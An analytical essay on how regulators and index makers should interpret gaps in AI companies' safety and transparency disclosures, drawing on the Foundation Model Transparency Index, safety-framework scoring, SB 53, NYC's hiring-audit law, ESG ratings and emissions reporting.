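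| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

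Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and they account for 4.7 points of the 6.1-point fall. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than two points, from 56 to about 54.

Some of the drop for Anthropic and Mistral may come from who wrote the reports. In 2024, facts that companies made public during the scoring added 14.2 points to the average score. If Anthropic and Mistral each lost that many points because the index team could only search for published facts, the average for the nine would fall by about three points. The effect was probably smaller for Anthropic, which lost five points and discussed its draft scores with the team at length. Mistral lost 37 points, far too many for this to explain the whole drop.

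The new set of questions is harder to adjust for. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the last stage of development. The team also began to require published code and prompts before it counted a test as reproducible. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking only for the five largest sources of each kind of training data.

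Since the changes went in both directions, it's impossible to tell from the totals how much the changes affected the average. IBM and Writer did better on the new questions than on the old ones, so a lower score wasn't inevitable. But the team also supplied sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format almost throughout, so part of its gain may come from knowing what the graders wanted.

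A researcher could settle the matter by scoring the 2025 reports on the 2024 questions. Comparing the nine companies' answers to the nine unchanged questions would be quicker, with only 81 pairs to read, but those questions cover a small part of the index. Until somebody does either, the scores mainly show that the companies moved apart. IBM and Writer rose a long way, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI fell a long way, and the other four fell by less than ten points.

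### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Comparing a company's answers from the two years avoids most of these problems. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its Jurassic-2 model took 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), about 6 × 10²³ calculations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It put the carbon emissions at 200 to 300 tonnes. For its 2025 model, Jamba 1.6, it gave none of these figures. On the environment, it wrote that its cloud providers have sustainability programmes and linked to pages from Google and Amazon.

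AI21 Labs evidently knew how to calculate such figures, so being unable to measure them would be a poor excuse. It could also have earned the points by stating that only its cloud providers had the data. But the old figures describe a different model, and its staff may not have repeated the calculation. They might also have found that the new figures looked worse, or decided that competitors could use them. A regulator could narrow down the possible reasons by asking whether the company calculated the figures for Jamba.

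AI21 Labs also became vaguer about its hardware without losing a point, because the index scores answers only as yes or no. In 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU chips. In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. This is one of the easiest facts to disclose, and nine of the 13 companies did so, so OpenAI is unlikely to have left it out because it didn't know the answer or found it too much work to give. The provider's name has little to do with safety, so a regulator can learn something from the omission about OpenAI's willingness to answer questions but almost nothing about its safeguards.

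Other apparent withdrawals are changes in a company's practice. Mistral lost a point because anyone could download its 2024 model, Mistral 7B, but not its 2025 model, Mistral Medium 3. Its practice was public knowledge in both years.

A company can also stop reporting something it still does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking its rules. The card for o3, its flagship model in the 2025 index, has much less on enforcement, mainly that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. Enforcement has clearly continued, since the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use of its systems, but a reader who compared only the two cards might conclude that OpenAI had cut back. A regulator should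 search a company's other publications before concluding from a missing answer that the company has dropped a practice.

#### New models and lost answers

Companies seem to lose answers when they replace a model. Bommasani and colleagues compared eight developers' scores on 13 major topics across the 2023 and 2024 editions of the index, which used identical questions. Scores fell in only six of the 104 combinations of company and topic, all at Anthropic, Google and Stability AI, each of which was assessed on a new model. No scores fell at AI21 Labs, Meta or OpenAI, the three developers assessed on the same model as before.

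Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, but there is a simple reason to expect companies to drop answers when they launch a new model. Deleting a published figure, such as the size of a training run, achieves little because others have copied it, but a company can leave the figure out when it launches the next model. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour it wanted the model to avoid, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no similar list anywhere else. A regulator who wants to catch dropped answers should therefore compare the documents for each new model with those for the one it replaces, instead of waiting for a yearly questionnaire.

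#### From a blank to a refusal

In other cases, Wan and colleagues found, companies now acknowledge or justify gaps on questions they had previously left blank. Amazon acknowledged on 33 of the 100 questions that it doesn't disclose the information, and Google did so on 30. Anthropic repeated one sentence on 27, saying that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect the company's competitive position.

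Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that competitors could combine the exact amount of computing power it used with details of the model's design and training data to work out its methods. IBM and Writer publish their figures, which weakens the argument a little, but the developers thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about it, and they may have more to protect. Google also cited the lack of an industry standard for measuring environmental impact. Without a standard, a figure might be hard to compare with others, but that doesn't explain why Google gives no estimate.

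#### A missing survey

A company can also drop out of a scheme altogether. In 2026, xAI didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey, for the first time since the index's first edition. It had answered months before, so it must have known what the survey was for. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh in the index, and the missing reply probably explains only a little of that. The institute could show how much by publishing the score xAI would have received with its previous answers carried forward.

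### Documents that arrive after the model

System cards and similar reports are most useful on the day a model comes out, because customers are deciding whether to use it and outsiders are starting to test it. A developer that publishes its report a month later may have had a slow legal review, or it may have released the model before finishing the tests.

Results from the Transparency Index suggest that developers can publish on time when they want to. In the 2025 edition, 12 of the 13 companies, all except Midjourney, tested their model's capabilities before release and published the results at the same time as the model. Only four did the same for risks: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The other eight could publish capability results on launch day, so paperwork is unlikely to be the main obstacle to publishing risk results then too.

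According to Wan and colleagues, capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits, so a developer may hold back risk results even when they are no worse than its competitors'. When a developer loses a point, readers can't tell whether it never ran the tests, published the results afterwards or published too little.

Late documents eventually show researchers what a company had left unreported. The index team scored AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 in October 2023, but the company didn't publish its first model card for Jurassic-2 until early 2024, while it was preparing its report for the index. Readers can now check what the company had to report during those months. A researcher could collect many such cases, record how late each document was, and compare the late documents with those published on time. If the late ones contained more failed tests or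 more untested risks, a regulator could estimate what lateness indicates.

#### The duty in California

Publishing late can now be illegal for the largest models. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the release date, the intended uses, the kinds of output the model produces and a way for users to contact the company, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must add more about risk, including the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outsiders played. A developer can put all this in its system card, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

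The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The training run that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 used less than 1/150 of that amount. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the extra duties for large developers begin at annual revenue of $500 million. Many developers that answer voluntary questionnaires will therefore remain free to publish late.

For covered developers, a missing report at launch is much stronger evidence than it used to be, because it means the company either broke the law or believes the law doesn't apply. A developer could argue, for example, that an updated model isn't a "substantially modified" one. A regulator can then ask what changed in the model and whether the company reran its risk tests, which is more useful than asking why the report is missing.

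### Weakened safety pledges

Developers can also take back promises. Several once pledged to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, whatever their competitors did. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges.

Some of the changes are more explicit than others. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

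A serious argument for the new wording is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models. The reviewers answer that every developer can use the same reasoning, so each waits for the others and all their standards fall. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed a pause that companies in several countries, including the US and China, would begin at the same time and be able to verify. But the institute points out that neither company has defined what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

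Several panel members are prominent advocates of action on AI risk, as Axios notes, so they may judge a conditional pledge more harshly than other readers would. But the wording is public, so anyone can compare the versions.

If a developer deletes a promise to pause on its own, that is strong evidence that it doesn't firmly intend to do so. It is weaker evidence that the developer's intentions have changed, because it may never have meant to pause alone, and the new text may only be more honest. A company that keeps an impressive promise it doesn't expect to honour looks better to outsiders than one that edits the promise to match its plans, just as a British company that falsely claims full compliance with a governance code looks better than one that admits departing from it.

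The change is also weak evidence about the rest of a developer's safety work. Anthropic still received the institute's highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, despite the criticism. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no published framework, so they had no pledge to weaken. If regulators punished developers more for withdrawing a promise than for never making one, developers would learn never to make promises. It is fairer to consider both how a developer's commitments have changed and how strong they still are, and to use the withdrawal mainly to decide what to ask.

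In California, SB 53 requires a large developer to review its frontier AI framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This works like a comply-or-explain rule applied to the company's own promises, and the justification can be tested in the same way, by checking whether it gives a specific reason, an alternative practice and a time limit. "We updated our thresholds to reflect industry developments" gives none of these. "We will no longer pause on our own, because two competitors have released models with the same capability; we will restrict access to ours until an outside team has tested it, and review this rule in June" gives all three, whether or not a regulator agrees with it.

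A developer could still write a thin justification, as many British boards do, or argue that a change wasn't material. It might also keep its boldest promises in a blog post or voluntary policy outside the legal framework, where the duty to justify changes presumably wouldn't apply. Regulators and researchers should therefore save dated copies of those pages too, because without the old text they may not be able to show that a promise was removed.

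## How indices turn gaps into scores

A regulator who notices that a promise has disappeared can ask the company why, but the makers of an index have to score the gap. The score they choose can determine which company ranks higher.

### Four ways to score a blank

Suppose an index asks ten yes-or-no questions about safety practices and gives a point for each yes. Company A answers yes to six and no to one, and leaves three blank. Company B answers yes to seven and no to three. Both tell the truth. B left nothing blank, so it scores 70% under any rule, but A's score depends on what the index does with its three blanks:

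| Rule | Company A | Company B | Assumed chance that a blank hides a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count blanks as zero | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Leave blanks out | 86% | 70% | 86% |
| Fill in the peer average (here, half of peers say yes) | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Report a range from worst to best case | 60% to 90% | 70% | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The range follows a method that the economist Charles Manski developed for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. The lower end assumes that all three hidden answers are no, and the upper end assumes that all three are yes. A's true score must lie between them.

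The other three rules each guess at the same unknown, the chance q that a blank hides a yes:

A's expected score = (6 + 3q) ÷ 10.

A scorer who counts blanks as zero sets q to 0. A scorer who leaves them out assumes that A would have done as well on the questions it skipped as on those it answered, which sets q to six sevenths. A scores higher than B when q is above one third.

A likelihood ratio gives a better guess than any of these rules. In the earlier invented example with even odds, a blank with a ratio of 4 left a 20% chance that the company had the practice. If that holds for each of A's three blanks, A's expected score is 66%, behind B. With a ratio of 1.33, the chance was about 43%, which would raise A's expected score to 73%, ahead of B.

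The starting odds matter too. A answered yes to six of the seven questions it answered, so a scorer might put the odds that it lacks any given practice at 1:6. A blank with a likelihood ratio of 4 changes those odds to 4:6, which gives a 60% chance of a yes and an expected score of 78%. Starting at 1:6 is reasonable only if the skipped questions concern practices about as common as the others.

### Three assumptions about missing answers

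Statisticians classify missing data by its cause, using terms that go back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. In the simplest case, the cause has nothing to do with the companies, as when a faulty web form loses one answer in ten. Data like this are called *missing completely at random*, and a researcher can leave out the blanks and lose only some precision.

In the second case, traits that the researcher can see explain the blanks. Statisticians call this *missing at random*, which is a confusing name. Suppose 80 of 100 large developers have an incident process, and 40 of 100 small ones do. A tenth of the large developers skip the question, and half of the small ones skip it because they are short of staff. Within each group, developers with and without a process skip it equally often. Among those that answer, 92 of 140 say yes, or 66%, although the true share is 60%. The researcher can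 correct this by working out the share for each group (80% and 40%) and averaging the two, since the groups are the same size.

In the third case, *missing not at random*, whether a company answers depends on what the answer would be. Suppose 100 developers have an incident process and 100 don't, and 10% of the first group and 40% of the second leave the question blank. The researcher sees 90 yeses, 60 noes and 50 blanks. Leaving out the blanks gives an estimate of 60%, as does filling them with the average of the other answers. Counting them as zero gives 45%. The true share is 50%, but the researcher can't tell this from the answers, because the same counts could come from an industry in which anywhere from 45% to 70% of developers have a process.

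Gaps in safety reporting usually belong to this third kind. Companies tend to disclose what makes them look good, and the US health plans that stopped publishing their scores gave poorer care on average than those that continued. Silence about security can instead be a sign of strong protections, since a company that has them may have more details to keep secret. Some gaps follow visible traits, such as a company's size or whether it builds models at all. A scorer should correct for those first, but that correction can't remove the part that depends on the hidden answer.

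### Zero for no public evidence

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Apple signed the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. For each indicator, a company got one point if the researchers found enough evidence in its own documents, and zero if they found too little or none. They didn't use leaks or press reports.

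The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence, because only the commitment on public reporting requires publication. They still think it is fair to score public evidence, since companies can control their scores by deciding what to publish.

The insider threat indicator shows how a zero can mislead. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI zero because they found no evidence that it had a programme to detect insider threats. In April 2025, three and a half months after their cut-off date, OpenAI told the OECD that it had a dedicated insider threat team. Either the company set up the team in the meantime, or it got a zero only because it hadn't published anything about the team.

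#### Rebuilding a range

Wang and colleagues give a reason for every score, so readers can work out how many zeros reflect a lack of evidence. Adobe, for example, earned 11 of 30 points, or 37%. For ten of its 19 zeros, the researchers found no relevant evidence. Three of those ten fall under the commitment to public reporting, which includes publishing safety evaluations. Those three zeros are correct whatever Adobe does internally, because it had promised to publish.

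The other seven concern practices, including three on the security of model weights. Adobe might have all seven or none, so its score could be anywhere from 37% to 60%. The range would be wider if it also allowed for the nine zeros where the researchers found something but judged it insufficient. Even at 60%, Adobe would be well behind OpenAI. Ranges are therefore enough to rank some pairs of companies, but not others, such as A and B.

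#### When the question doesn't apply

Wang and colleagues gave companies full marks on commitments that didn't apply to them. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they got full marks on the commitment to watermark such content. That helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, with an average of 92%. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was about 84%.

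The effect is largest for Palantir, a data analysis company, which has 14 points in the list of individual scores. It received seven of them by default because it isn't a leading model developer and its models don't produce images or audio. Its score is 47% with the default points. It would be 30% if the scorers left out those seven questions (7 of 23) and 23% if they counted them as zero.

Wang and colleagues seem to have wavered over this. Their text puts Palantir at 36.7%, which is what it would score with the default points for watermarking but not the three for weight security. They also give two averages for weight security across all companies, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results, and Palantir's three points account for the whole difference. The best rule is to leave out a question that doesn't apply, provided somebody has checked that it doesn't, because full marks reward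 a company for work it never had to do.

### Scoring documents

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks on a finer scale than yes or no, and the median score was 18%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment.

Cohere got almost no credit for explaining an omission. Its framework leaves out the risk that models act autonomously or copy themselves because, it says, studies of how likely this is are still immature. It scored no more than 10% on the criterion for justifying such exclusions. A developer that said nothing would have scored 0%, so the scale gives companies little reason to explain what they leave out.

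Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, partly because considering all public documents, as SaferAI had in an earlier edition, would favor large companies, which publish more. The narrower approach is fairer but leaves out relevant evidence. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how it had people attack its models without a fixed script, but its framework doesn't mention this. The researchers couldn't tell whether the practice had continued, so they were unsure whether to credit it.

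A framework can also earn points for promises that a company doesn't keep. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the opposite one, that a thin framework may omit a company's good practices. They maintain, however, that a low score probably means the framework, read at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That conclusion is fair for the document but less safe for the company, because companies can rank differently when other evidence is considered. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in their assessment, while AI Lab Watch, which considers broader evidence such as model cards and safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

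The Transparency Index avoids part of this problem because its questions are about disclosure. If it asks whether a developer discloses its energy use and the developer has published nothing, "no" is the true answer. A zero is a mistake only if the scorers missed something that the developer had published. (A developer can also earn the point by admitting that it lacks the information and naming who has it.)

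To catch mistakes, Wan and colleagues had two people independently score each of the 1,300 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. When the companies saw their draft scores, they corrected or added to an average of 18.9 answers each. In the White House study, two researchers agreed on only 75.6% of 480 scores before discussion. Roughly half the answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, and 75.6% is only halfway between that and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as one to "protect children".

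High agreement shows that two people read the same evidence in the same way, but they may not have had all the evidence. Wan and colleagues, for example, found that their AI agent and their staff each turned up material that the other had missed.

### Grades from experts

For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had eight experts give letter grades in the areas they knew. It kept individual grades confidential and stated no rule for missing evidence, so outsiders can't tell how any one expert treated a gap.

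The results suggest that the experts usually, but not always, treated a missing document as a failure. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published safety framework, and both got an F in that area. Each averaged 0.55 on a scale where an F is worth 0, so at least one expert must have given each company a higher grade. Z.ai had no published framework either, but it averaged 0.88. The experts acknowledged its investment in its safety team and its promise to show regulators its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) if a model proved too risky.

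An expert can use context that a fixed rule would ignore. The institute gave its panel a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese developers work under binding rules on subjects that American developers cover in voluntary policies. This corrects for a visible trait, the country where a company is based. The drawback of relying on experts is that two of them may treat the same blank answer differently, and nobody outside the panel can find out why.

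The institute left out the question of how much developers invest in protecting their model weights. It says it can't assess this because they rarely disclose it. The omission spares companies that protect their weights well but don't disclose their investment an undeserved zero, but it also means that no company can raise its score in the index by disclosing its investment.

### What ESG ratings show about filling gaps

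ESG rating agencies have the longest experience of scoring incomplete reports. Investors use their ratings to compare companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The agencies often fill gaps with estimates. Some apply a fixed rule, such as a penalty for missing data. Others estimate a figure from industry and economic data, or train a statistical model on companies that do report. Such a model works only if companies that don't report resemble those that do, after the agency accounts for size, industry and other visible traits.

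Kotsantonis and Serafeim (2019), in *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG Data*, argue that these different methods cause large disagreements between agencies. They also cite a study in which companies that disclosed more had ratings that varied more. This may be because agencies give similar low marks to companies that report almost nothing, and start to disagree when they have something to interpret. If so, agreement about a company that reports little doesn't show that the agencies know much about it.

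The size of the disagreement is clear. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies. On average the correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For credit ratings the figure is 0.99. The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

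- *Measurement* (56%): agencies judge the same subject by different indicators. One might assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- *Scope* (38%): agencies cover different subjects. One might include lobbying while another doesn't.
- *Weight* (6%): agencies disagree about how much each subject matters.

This breakdown doesn't count gap filling separately. Different estimates for the same missing figure would show up mainly as measurement, along with every other difference in how the agencies judge a subject. Gaps can't explain all the measurement differences, since Berg and colleagues found that the agencies don't always agree closely even on facts from public records. The small share for weights is useful to know because critics of an index often start by arguing about its weights.

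Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rates a company highly in one category tends to rate it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. It could also affect how gaps are scored, because an analyst who admires a company may treat its missing answers leniently. Anthropic came first in all six areas of the December 2025 AI Safety Index, which could reflect such an effect or better practices. Having different experts grade different areas, as the institute partly does, reduces the risk.

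Their sample also shows how leaving out incomplete cases can skew results. Refinitiv, one of the six rating agencies, gave the 4,013 companies it rated an average score of 50.9. Its average for the 924 companies that all six agencies rated was 73.5. An analyst who kept only those 924 would get an overly favourable picture of the whole market.

Sometimes the rater creates the gap. SASB, which sets standards for sustainability reporting, found cases of companies reporting information that data providers hadn't collected. A company that scores zero on a question it answered publicly has good reason to distrust the index.

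### Should silence count as zero?

The case for scoring blanks as zero rests largely on incentives, because any rule that scores a blank above a no rewards companies for hiding bad answers. Suppose company B leaves its three noes blank. If the index leaves blanks out, B's score rises from 70% to 100%. If the index fills them with a peer average of 50%, B gets 85%. If the index counts them as zero, B stays at 70%.

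Counting blanks as zero also rewards companies that have a practice and disclose it. This seems to have worked in the Transparency Index, since companies published a good deal of new information when they took part in 2024. A company can usually disclose a practice much more easily than an outsider can investigate it, so it is reasonable to expect the company to provide the information.

Scorers can also point out that companies could evidently publish much of the missing information. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer whose framework matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. In the White House study, at least one company earned a point on each of the three indicators for weight security.

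One objection is that the score measures publicity. The six highest scorers in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The members may well be more careful, but the scores can't distinguish greater care from other advantages. The members are also large or well-funded companies with staff to write policies, and the forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments.

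Scorers who accept a public statement at face value can also give too much credit. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If a blank and a "no" both score zero, a company with a weak practice has no reason to admit it, because leaving the answer blank is less embarrassing.

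Scoring a blank answer as zero is fair when a company has promised to publish the information or when the index explicitly measures transparency. But there is a strong objection to doing this for questions about a company's practices. If the question is whether a company protects its model weights, a zero for silence is a guess that it doesn't, and readers should be able to see that.

An index could separate missing answers from noes by publishing two figures for each company, the share of questions it answered and the range its score could fall in. Company A's entry would show 70% answered and a range of 60% to 90%, while company B's would show 100% answered and a score of 70%. B would get credit for honestly answering no to three questions, and A could narrow its range only by answering more. Like current scores, these figures would not show which company is safer.

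Companies would probably advertise the upper end of their range, and newspapers would still want a single ranking. An index that needs one number could count silence as zero and mark each zero based only on silence. Kotsantonis and Serafeim similarly ask ESG agencies to distinguish clearly between data that companies reported and data the agency inferred. Wang and colleagues' published reasons already make this possible for the White House commitments, as Adobe's range shows. The Future of Life Institute would have to ask its experts to record which of their grades depend on missing evidence.

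## How regulators check a gap and what they may conclude

Counting a blank as zero in an index is a guess about what the company does. A regulator can often find out by searching for the answer, asking the company, inspecting it, or waiting until a law requires every company to answer. People have tried all four, and the results show what was behind some of the gaps and how easily a check can go wrong.

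### New York City's missing hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, they have had to get the software independently audited every year and post the results online. The auditor compares how often the software passes people of different sexes and races. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a low ratio and keep using the software.

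For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audit reports as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found reports from 18. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted one.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one of them may need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process, and outsiders cannot check those descriptions.

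The paper calls this situation *null compliance*. Outsiders can't treat a missing document as a violation because they don't know whether the law applies. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be withholding it. It may notify applicants by email, or it may have posted the documents where nobody can find them. Some of these are violations and others are legal. Since nobody knows how many employers the law covers, 18 of 391 can't be turned into a compliance rate.

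There is some evidence that employers held back bad results. The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took its report down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. (It may simply have stopped using the software. It didn't reply when the researchers asked.)

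An employer could have a sound financial reason to withhold a report. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the report as evidence could cost far more. The posted audits are therefore likely to be better than the missing ones, but a regulator can't infer from this what any one employer is withholding.

#### A check on the city's own checks

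In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. One company could account for several potential violations, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

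All 32 companies had posted something, so the comptroller's count is evidence about filled-in answers, with little bearing on employers that posted nothing. It does show how much the findings depend on who checks. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department also told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by phoning the city's 311 helpline with trial complaints about hiring software. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. If most complaints get lost, the department would receive few whether or not employers were breaking the law, so the lack of complaints provides almost no evidence that employers complied.

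The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It rarely looked for violations on its own, and sources differ on whether it had the power to. *Null Compliance* describes the department as unable to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Perhaps the department can follow leads but can't compel employers to hand over documents.

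The city could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses software in hiring and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, why. An employer that now posts nothing would then have to make a claim that an inspector could test. The organiser of an AI questionnaire can do the same by first asking whether a question applies.

### When the answer was there all along

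The students also missed reports that existed. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, emailed employers in two rounds on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audit reports. Another employer said that it used such software elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use it for jobs in New York.

Searchers can also mistake other documents for audit reports. The students had instructions to record anything that might be relevant, and only 31% of the documents they identified as audit reports actually were audit reports. The rest included diversity statements and privacy notices.

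The 2025 Transparency Index gives a better idea of where searches fail. Wan and colleagues had both staff and an AI agent search for information, and the two missed different kinds of facts. Facts about training data and computing power are usually deep inside a few long documents. On these questions the agent added at most one item per company, while the staff found up to eight that the agent had missed. Facts about how people use a model and which rules apply to them are scattered over many web pages, where the agent found three to 14 items per company that the staff had missed. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so someone who knew the subject had to check everything.

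Two searches also allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If the searchers work independently,

missed by both ≈ (found only by staff × found only by the agent) ÷ found by both.

In the index, only the staff found the answer to an average of eight questions per company, and only the agent found the answer to an average of 13. Wan and colleagues don't report how many answers both found. If it were 20, both would have missed about five more (8 × 13 ÷ 20). The true number missed is probably higher, because two searchers tend to look in the same obvious places and miss the same obscure ones.

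Asking the company about a gap is often quicker than searching a third time. Companies in the index had a week to send a first reply to their draft scores. AI21 Labs gained 19 points from its corrections, about twice the average, even though it had written its own report. A regulator who treated AI21's first submission as complete would have counted many gaps that one exchange of emails could close.

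Corrections are biased, though, because companies have more reason to report points they were wrongly denied than points they were wrongly given. A regulator who invites corrections should therefore recheck a small random sample of the points it has awarded.

### What mandatory emissions reporting revealed

A law that requires every company to answer allows a cleaner test, because researchers can then see what the silent companies had withheld. No such law has yet produced enough data on AI safety practices, but climate reporting has moved from voluntary to mandatory disclosure.

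Companies listed in the UK have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. Many already did so voluntarily. Matthews, Gerged and Elheddad (2024), in *Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms*, compared these volunteers with companies that had not reported. The volunteers emitted more, so a missing report was not a sign of higher emissions. Volunteers tend to be larger companies, and larger companies emit more.

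Investors seem to have punished the silent companies anyway. After the law took effect, their market value fell relative to that of the volunteers, and the difference lasted until at least 2020. Matthews and colleagues think the law made the volunteers' earlier figures more credible, while the silent companies lost credibility.

US data suggest the opposite. Crippa, Berg and Rigobon (2026), in *Corporate Omissions*, studied about 8,300 US public companies a year from 2012 to 2023, as the share that disclosed their direct emissions rose from roughly 4% to 17%. Data providers usually estimate the emissions of a company that doesn't disclose from those of similar companies that do, but Crippa and colleagues let the chance of disclosing depend on the emissions themselves. In their model, the heavier emitter of two otherwise similar companies is less likely to disclose, and allowing for this raises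 the estimate of average emissions by 15% to 19%.

The effect is small for a single company. A company with emissions one standard deviation higher has about a 44% chance of disclosing, apparently down from a baseline of 50%. The heavier emitter is therefore about 1.1 times (56 ÷ 50) as likely to stay silent. This bias can badly distort an estimate for a whole economy, even though a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about one company.

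The model assumes a relationship between disclosure and the undisclosed figures, and Crippa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this assumption directly. They could, however, compare earlier estimates with the real figures for 175 companies that began to disclose during the period. Estimates by Trucost, a commercial data provider, were too low for the heaviest emitters, and the new model's estimates were closer. That is encouraging, although companies that eventually disclose may differ from those that never do.

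The totals look less convincing, and the correction may well be too large. The model estimates that US public companies directly emitted 8,572 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022. The US Environmental Protection Agency counted 6,343 million tonnes for the entire country that year, including other greenhouse gases. Public companies also emit abroad, which could explain some of the difference, but about 70% of the model's total comes from companies with neither a figure of their own nor one from Trucost.

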